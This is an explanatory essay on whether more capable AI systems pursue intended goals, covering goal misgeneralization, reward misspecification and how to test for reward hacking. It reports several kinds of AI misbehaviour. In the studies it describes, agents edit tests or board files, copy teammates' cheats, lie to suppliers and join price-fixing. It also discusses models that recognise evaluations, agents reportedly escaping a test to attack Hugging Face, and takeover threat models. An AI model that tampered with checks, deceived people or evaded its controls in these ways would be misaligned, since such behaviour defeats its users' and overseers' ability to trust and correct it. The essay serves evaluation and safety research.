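Suppose two firms each hire one person from three applicants, one of whom is outstanding. The firms choose in a random order. Each firm can rely on its own manager or on an algorithm that both can buy. The algorithm ranks the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. Each manager ranks that applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%, and the managers' mistakes are independent.

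If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list, so one of them gets the outstanding applicant 80% of the time. If both use their managers, the firm that chooses first gets this applicant 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm's manager chooses between the outstanding applicant and one ordinary one, and picks the outstanding one 65% of the time (the 50% when that applicant is first on the manager's list, plus half of the 30% when that applicant is second). One of the firms therefore gets the outstanding applicant 50% + 0.5 × 65% = 82.5% of the time, which is more often than with the algorithm.

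Neither firm has a reason to go back to its manager, though. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its manager | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its manager | 41.25% | 38% |
| The algorithm | 47.5% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, each has a 40% chance, compared with 41.25% if both use their managers. Their combined chances are highest, at 85.5%, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other its manager, because the manager can catch some of the algorithm's mistakes.

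The loss in this example is small, and it disappears if the algorithm is good enough. If the algorithm ranked the outstanding applicant first 70% of the time and second 20% of the time, one of the two firms sharing it would hire that person 90% of the time. The argument also depends on the managers making different mistakes. Firms that buy from different AI companies might not get the same variety, since AI reviewers of research papers repeated one another's points far more than human reviewers did.

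When firms share a decision system, the effects can be worse for the people it misjudges than for the firms. If ten employers each independently have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is about one in ten million. If they all use one algorithm with the same error rate, the chance is one in five. Waymo's cars also share software, so a fault in how they respond to school buses can affect thousands of cars at once, though a successful repair can also reach all of them.

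## Does a more competent system pursue the intended goal more reliably?

More competent AI systems make fewer mistakes and understand instructions better, but they are also better at finding ways to score well without doing what their users meant. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how much the score can differ from the intended goal, as costs differed from health needs in the hospital algorithm.

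### Can any level of ability go with any goal?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence, he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a step towards something else.

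A chess program, for example, searches for moves that raise its chance of winning. If a programmer reverses one sign in the code, the same search looks for moves that lose, and searching deeper makes the program lose more reliably.

Some philosophers hold that moral truths motivate anyone who understands them. If so, a sufficiently intelligent system would come to have good goals. The usual reply is that a system could predict perfectly what people consider wrong without being moved by it, as some criminals seem to do. Defenders of the view can answer that those criminals don't fully understand moral truths, but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against the view.

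A second objection is that ability and desire are linked in every mind we know. For example, a drug that made an addict far more intelligent might also change what the addict craved. This objection is plausible, and it counts against the idea that goals stay fixed as ability grows, but it gives no reason to expect the goals to change into the ones a developer intended.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of ability and goals are possible, and it is a good reason not to infer good goals from high ability. But developers train systems rather than picking them at random from all the possible ones, and training shapes ability and goals together. We therefore can't use the thesis to estimate how often training produces bad goals.

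### Trying to help and being able to

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano separated what a system is trying to do from how well it does it. He calls an AI aligned with someone if it is trying to do what that person wants. If it buys apples because it wrongly thinks the person wants apples, it has made a mistake but is still aligned. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called this property "intent alignment".

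Suppose two AI shopping assistants order the wrong apples, one because it misread the list and the other because it chose a shop that pays its developer a commission. Better reading comprehension would fix the first assistant's mistake. It wouldn't change the second assistant's choice, though it might help that assistant write a more convincing explanation for it.

Competence removes failures caused by lack of ability, almost by definition. People disagree about whether it also affects how often a system pursues the wrong goal.

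A more competent system may pursue the intended goal more reliably because many instructions are ambiguous, and working out what somebody meant takes ability. A weak coding system told to "clean up the test folder" might delete the tests, while a stronger one would infer that the user wanted the folder tidied. Some of the most important facts about what people want are also very easy to learn, such as that they don't want to be killed.

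The argument for worry is that a more competent system has more ways to get a high score. A weak coding system may be able to pass a test only by fixing the bug, if it can pass at all, while a stronger one may also find that it can edit the test file. The stronger system can probably infer that the user wanted the bug fixed, but if training rewarded passing tests, it may edit the test anyway.

### Choosing the option with the best score

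A simple calculation shows when searching harder for a high score helps. Suppose a system picks whichever of 100 options has the highest proxy score, and each score is the option's true value plus an error. True value and error are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same standard deviation, which we use as the unit of measurement.

- The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is about 2.51 standard deviations above average.
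- The variances of true value and error add up, so the proxy's standard deviation is √(1 + 1) = 1.41, and the top score is about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5.
- True value supplies half of the proxy's variance, so on average it supplies half of any given score. The winner's true value is about 1.8.

A more competent system can consider more options, or better ones, which has much the same effect as a larger search:

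| Options | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value | True value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

As the search grows, the proxy score exceeds the true value by a wider margin, and anyone who trusted the scores would get much less than they expected. But the true value also keeps rising, so with errors of this kind, a more competent system is always better for the user.

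That changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. On a bell curve, an error of ten standard deviations practically never happens. Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*², for any *x* above 1. About one option in 100 then has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. No option's true value is nearly that large, so the winner is nearly always one of the options with the largest errors. Its true value averages about 0.3 with 100 options and only 0.03 with 10,000, which is hardly better than picking at random.

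A grader who is sometimes a little too generous makes small errors. A bug in the grading software that gives full marks to an empty file is closer to a large loophole, and a more competent system is more likely to find it. Removing a few large loopholes from a scoring system may therefore help more than making its ordinary judgements slightly more precise.

The error may also depend on the true value. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a reward as a weighted average of how acceptable an answer really is and some irrelevant feature that raters liked. In one example, training on this reward lowers the share of acceptable answers, even though the reward seemed to predict acceptability well before training.

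### Agents that learned the wrong goal

A system can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play simple video games by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. In one game, CoinRun, an agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

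Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of competence, such as dying or getting stuck. The agent kept its skills in the new levels, but "go right" had worked as well as "get the coin" throughout training and was apparently easier to learn. In another game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys, and keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

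A third experiment is harder to interpret. An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, so the choice was reasonable, whether or not it was what the developer intended.

In CoinRun, the problem was easy to fix. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned to pursue the coin after practising in the new levels without reward information.

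The first two fixes required someone to notice that the coin was always in the same place. Language models learn from far more varied material, which should rule out many such coincidences, but no one could list all the rest. Greater competence wouldn't necessarily help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans using a model of the world and a separate, biased estimate of what earns rewards. If the model improves and the estimate doesn't, the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

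### Abler agents and flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested directly whether more capable agents do more damage with a flawed reward. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin and playing the video game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward and scored them on the true one. To vary capability, they mostly changed the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

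For five of the nine rewards, the larger agents did worse on the true reward. In four of these cases, performance dropped suddenly at the size where the agents switched strategies, so tests on smaller agents alone would have given little warning.

In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The intended goal was to keep journeys short, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller agents merged and slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped on the slip road and never merged. To see why this scores well, suppose that nine cars can travel at 100 km/h if the tenth stays put, but all ten travel at 80 km/h if it merges. Stopping the tenth car raises the average speed from 80 to 90 km/h, even though its passengers never arrive.

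The larger agents in the COVID task imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They counted as worse only because the true reward included the political damage from acting before the public could see a reason to. Someone who cared less about politics would have preferred the larger agents.

In the other four cases, larger agents did not do worse. In Riverraid, for example, the true reward was the game's ordinary score, but one substitute reward encouraged the agent to survive while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start, where it was safe.

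Pan and colleagues chose rewards that they knew were flawed, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real systems go wrong. Their results do show that a correlation between proxy and goal offers little protection, because the two were strongly correlated in most of their tests. The agents were also very small by current standards and had no representation of what people wanted. A language model can represent the fact that the passengers want to arrive, but some current models still cheat on a large share of tasks.

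### Are the remaining errors systematic or erratic?

A system that fails in a different way each time is less likely to be pursuing a wrong goal than one that always fails in the same way. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that more intelligent systems might fail more like people do, as a "hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour. The evidence at that time was a small survey in which one group ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

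Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this in AI systems. They gave each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. "Error incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

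Suppose a model tries to repair a program 100 times, and 70 of the repairs pass a test. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.7. Bias² is 0.3² = 0.09, variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the total error is 0.30. Error incoherence is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 70%.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, 500 programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more erratic as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

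Model size had a less consistent effect. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), their errors became more systematic on easy questions and somewhat more erratic on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their systematic error (bias) fell faster than their erratic error (variance), which suggests that they learned the correct goal before they could reach it reliably.

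Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense, because a model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would count as highly incoherent even though it almost never failed.

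The programming example supports this objection. For a single pass-or-fail test, error incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a model that passes 99% of the time scores 99% on incoherence. A rising score can therefore just mean the model is improving. But improvement can't easily explain the result for longer tasks, where the models did worse and their errors were nonetheless more erratic.

The critique also argues that a system that behaved well during tests but pursued another goal later would look friendly, with only small, erratic errors. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a system would have high bias, because it would consistently bring about an unwanted result. That is true of its behaviour as a whole, but the tests would detect the bias only if they included situations where the system acted on its other goal.

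Hägele and colleagues accepted some of the criticism, and in a revised summary they describe the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as "inconsistent". But one commenter on the critique made a good case that the results are relevant. If abilities carry over to new situations better than goals do, failures should be consistent, as they were in CoinRun. Erratic failures are therefore weak evidence that abilities do not carry over better than goals.

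The study is least informative about flawed rewards, because its tasks had clear right answers and little gap between the score and the intended goal. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect bias from a badly chosen training goal to dominate as other errors shrink, so they think reward hacking, or cheating learned from training rewards, deserves relatively more attention. Their expectation fits Pan and colleagues' results well.

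### What happens when the goal is wrong

Suppose a system succeeds at a share *c* of the tasks it takes on. Each success is worth 1 if it has the intended goal and costs *k* if it has a wrong one. If the chance of a wrong goal is *w*, the expected value per task is:

*c* × [(1 − *w*) − *w* × *k*]

Greater competence makes a good expected outcome better and a bad one worse. If success at a wrong goal does 99 times as much harm as success at the intended goal does good, the expected outcome is positive only when the chance of a wrong goal is below 1%. A more competent system can probably also do more damage with each success, which raises that ratio. The chance of a wrong goal would then have to fall as competence rises, just to keep the expected outcome from getting worse.

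Bostrom gave a reason to expect *k* to be large. Agents with very different final goals would have similar intermediate ones, because things like resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, applies a similar argument to systems trained to maximize long-term reward. The surest way to maximize a reward is to control it completely, which means preventing people from interfering. Cohen describes several training methods that would remove this incentive, but they all seem to make systems less capable, so a company that adopted one when its competitors didn't might fall behind.

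Christiano thinks that AI systems are already some way along this path. In his first Hinton Lecture, given in Toronto in November 2026, he called the risk of an AI takeover by late 2029 "high" (transcribed in Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By takeover, he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He argues that training produces models that seek high scores, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly.

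Christiano's main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and some 700 took part in the attack, according to Fakti's *Paul Christiano* (2026). Christiano says the incident unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome or aim for complete control. Those are large exceptions, so although the incident is good evidence that competent agents will break rules on a large scale to get a high score, it is much weaker evidence that they would seek power over people.

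Christiano has no model for calculating the probability of an AI takeover, and says any figure is a subjective opinion. He puts the risk at around 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, but hopes the actual risk is much lower because they won't build it that way. In September he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). These estimates rest on different assumptions, so comparing them doesn't show how much his view has changed.

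Others are more confident. Sohl-Dickstein expects training to make systems more capable and bring them closer to the goal they were trained on. If a powerful system's remaining errors are mostly erratic, different copies of it are also less likely to work towards the same bad result. These arguments are reassuring about goals learned by accident, like the one in CoinRun, but not about a badly chosen training goal, which every copy would share.

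Slower AI progress would also give researchers longer to find and fix flawed rewards, but forecasts of its speed differ. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that rapidly self-accelerating progress would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

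Erdil and Kokotajlo also discussed how much it matters that current AI systems mostly seem nice. This is evidence, because millions of people give these systems vague or careless instructions every day and usually get something close to what they meant. But for most of those requests, being helpful is also the best way to score well, so they are weaker evidence of what a more competent system would do when it could get a higher score some other way.

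## How can a test separate competence from pursuit of the intended goal?

Suppose two coding agents each attempt 100 programming tasks, and automatic tests mark the results. Agent A passes 80 tasks, but it cheats on 10 of these by writing code that returns the expected answers without solving the task. Agent B passes 74 and never cheats. A has the higher success rate, but B does what the user wanted on 74 tasks and A on only 70. A success rate doesn't separate competence from pursuit of the intended goal, because it counts a cheat as a success.

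### Counting only intended successes

A better score leaves out the cheats:

intended success rate = (tasks passed − tasks passed by cheating) ÷ tasks attempted

This gives 70% for A and 74% for B. It counts a cheat the same as any other failure, but a cheat is often worse because the user believes the program works. Suppose an intended success scores 1, an honest failure 0, and a cheat −*k*. If A improved to 78 intended successes and still cheated on 10 other tasks, its total would be 78 − 10*k*, which would exceed B's 74 only if *k* were below 0.4.

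The intended success rate doesn't show why A scored lower. The tester can find out by removing the loophole, for example by hiding the expected answers, and running the same tasks again. If A now passes 76, it is more competent than B and had cheated on six tasks it could have done properly. If it passes only 70, it had cheated only on tasks that were too hard for it.

All these scores depend on reviewers catching the cheating. If they notice only six of A's ten cheats, A appears to tie with B at 74%. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating by coding agents: extra hidden tests, a language model that reads the code, and a check for edited test files. The language model was highly effective in clear-cut cases, and the hidden tests added little.

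### Tasks that reveal cheating

One approach is to leave a shortcut in an otherwise ordinary task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave agents multi-step tasks in which they could skip a check, infer the answer from nearby data or tamper with the code that scored them. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

Another approach is to set a task that an agent can pass only by cheating. In early 2025, Palisade Research told language models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than they were. TIME reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, in a losing position, edited the file that recorded where the pieces stood, and its opponent resigned. Newer tests use programming problems in which one of the expected answers is wrong, so every correct program fails. These tasks make cheating easy to count, but they probably overstate how often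 an agent would cheat on work it could do honestly. A weak agent may also look honest because it can't work out how to cheat.

A tester can also keep the task the same and vary the incentives. If an agent cheats less when it expects somebody to read its code, it is responding at least partly to the risk of getting caught. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* found that cheating in four scenarios was highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so a rate measured with one wording may not hold for another.

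Reviewing the process as well as the result can show why an agent took a shortcut. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that Thaman found an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning in 72% of cheating episodes. Asking the model afterwards is less reliable. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

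Some of those models may have misunderstood the rules, which would be a failure of competence rather than pursuit of a wrong goal. But the models in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) showed that they knew users would not want the cheating, and disavowed it when asked.

### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI risks that includes a test of cheating. It pays for these public tests itself but also does private evaluations for AI companies. The table shows how often five models cheated across 25 scenarios.

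| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The three models that cheated least are also the three most capable. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks models with an index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general tests. As thezvi notes, Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads the index, with GPT-6.2 Astra close behind. In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and no model from a company other than Anthropic or OpenAI scored above 50.

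These five models show that a highly capable system need not cheat often, but they are weak evidence that capability reduces cheating. If capability and cheating were unrelated, there would still be a one-in-ten chance that the three most capable models were also the three that cheated least.

The developers' training methods could also explain the pattern. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places on the cheating test. Both companies may have worked harder to prevent cheating. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI concluded from its own tests that training techniques substantially shape cheating.

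AISI's cheating rates for successive OpenAI models show no clear trend. In cybersecurity tests with 475 runs per model, the rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Rankings also change from test to test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, 11%, on CheatBench, which the Center for AI Safety released in October 2026. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came next at 39%, so any OpenAI model in that ranking must have cheated at least 39% of the time. Yet OpenAI models took the first four places on Gray Swan's test, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The two tests covered some different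 models, but the choice of scenarios probably affects the rankings too. With 25 equally weighted scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as Fable 5.2.

Even a 0.8% cheating rate matters for an agent that often has the opportunity to cheat. Over 100 independent opportunities, the chance of at least one cheat would be about 55%. An agent can also fail its user without cheating. thezvi finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and often does more than the user asked for. An intended success rate would count these failures, which a cheating rate leaves out.

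### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most tests of cheating give each agent a task to do alone, but companies increasingly use agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had a programming problem in which one expected answer was wrong. The instructions banned writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

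In many of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in different conditions from several experiments.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

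A model's cheating rate can therefore vary with the setting. A company that tested GPT-5.6 Luna working alone would find that it rarely cheated, but might then see nearly every agent in a team cheat.

Seeing an accepted cheat may have suggested to agents that cheating was allowed, or simply shown them how to do it. Vaid found evidence for both explanations. When the record was empty, 30 of 68 agents cheated if they were told in their instructions that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 if they were not. This supports the first explanation. Most agents also copied a cheat when the record showed that the system had rejected it, which supports the second.

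An agent that sees the system accept a cheat could reasonably conclude that its users don't mind. If that is why agents copy the cheat, telling them that the test is faulty should reduce the copying. A note about the fault reduced it from 86% to 44% for the older GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Most Luna agents copied the cheat despite having good reason to think the result was worthless.

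Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a different experiment, agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

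Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved very differently from the OpenAI models, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

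### Scoring profit and honesty separately

Claude Opus 5.5 was less honest when it ran a simulated business. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has a year to make as much money as it can. The table shows average final balances over six runs and some of the conduct Andon Labs observed in these runs and in games where models competed.

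| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price-fixing in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing |

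Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. This separates dishonesty from bad memory, which is a failure of competence. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 for each soda, then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched that price.

GPT-6 Astra earned the most and did not lie, so a model could do well without being dishonest. But the results don't show that honesty increases earnings, since Opus 5.5 might have earned even less if it had told the truth. One test of honesty is also not enough, because a company that had seen only Vaid's results could have trusted Opus 5.5 to negotiate with its suppliers.

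A test of honest dealing also needs a measure of competence, because an agent can avoid lying by doing nothing. In a later Andon Labs test, three models each ran five real businesses for 77 hours, with $1,000 for each business. All 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* describes a business selling funeral programmes that made two sales but lost $503. Over such a short period, ranking by profit favoured the model that risked least, which is probably not what someone starting a business wants.

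### What clean test results can't rule out

If an agent cheats in a share *r* of runs, the chance of seeing no cheating in 25 independent runs is (1 − *r*)²⁵. When *r* is 11%, this chance is about 5%, so 25 clean runs are compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 11% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 clean runs. Claude Opus 5.5's 84 clean runs in Vaid's experiments are compatible with a rate of up to 3.5%, or more if runs on the same problem tend to have the same outcome.

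More runs don't help if the system behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose an agent recognizes 90% of test tasks and never cheats on those, but cheats on 20% of all other tasks. It would cheat on 2% of test tasks and 20% of its real work, however many times the tester ran it. The test could also overstate cheating, if an agent cheats more when a task is obviously artificial.

This problem may be growing. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 express suspicion that they are being evaluated more often than Anthropic's other recent models do, which makes their real-world behaviour harder to assess. Mythos 5.2 was also better at concealment than earlier Claude models in several tests, though Anthropic considers its overall performance on those tests low. Reviewing a random sample of an agent's real work would reduce the problem,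 because the agent would have no artificial test to recognize.

Varying the chance of getting caught has a similar weakness, because it works only if the agent believes what the tester says about that chance.

### Do people have to pass the same test?

The studies comparing AI systems with physicians, judges and forecasters mostly scored people's answers. They did not give people a tempting loophole and count how many used it. Some buyers invent a rival quote to get a lower price, so a human vending-machine manager might cheat too.

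The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes a "broad pattern" of misconduct by AI agents that Harvard Business School researchers told to maximize profit. It compares this pattern with the behaviour of firms, and the comparison suggests that the instruction is partly to blame. To find out whether AI systems are less honest than people, a test would have to give both the same business, the same instructions and the same chance of getting caught.

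AI systems may warrant stricter testing than people even if both cheat at similar rates. An employee who cheats can lose a job or a licence, and employers can check references before hiring. A model faces no such penalty, and thousands of copies can share the same tendency to cheat. A model is also much easier to test, since a company can give it the same opportunity to cheat 300 times before giving it any real work.
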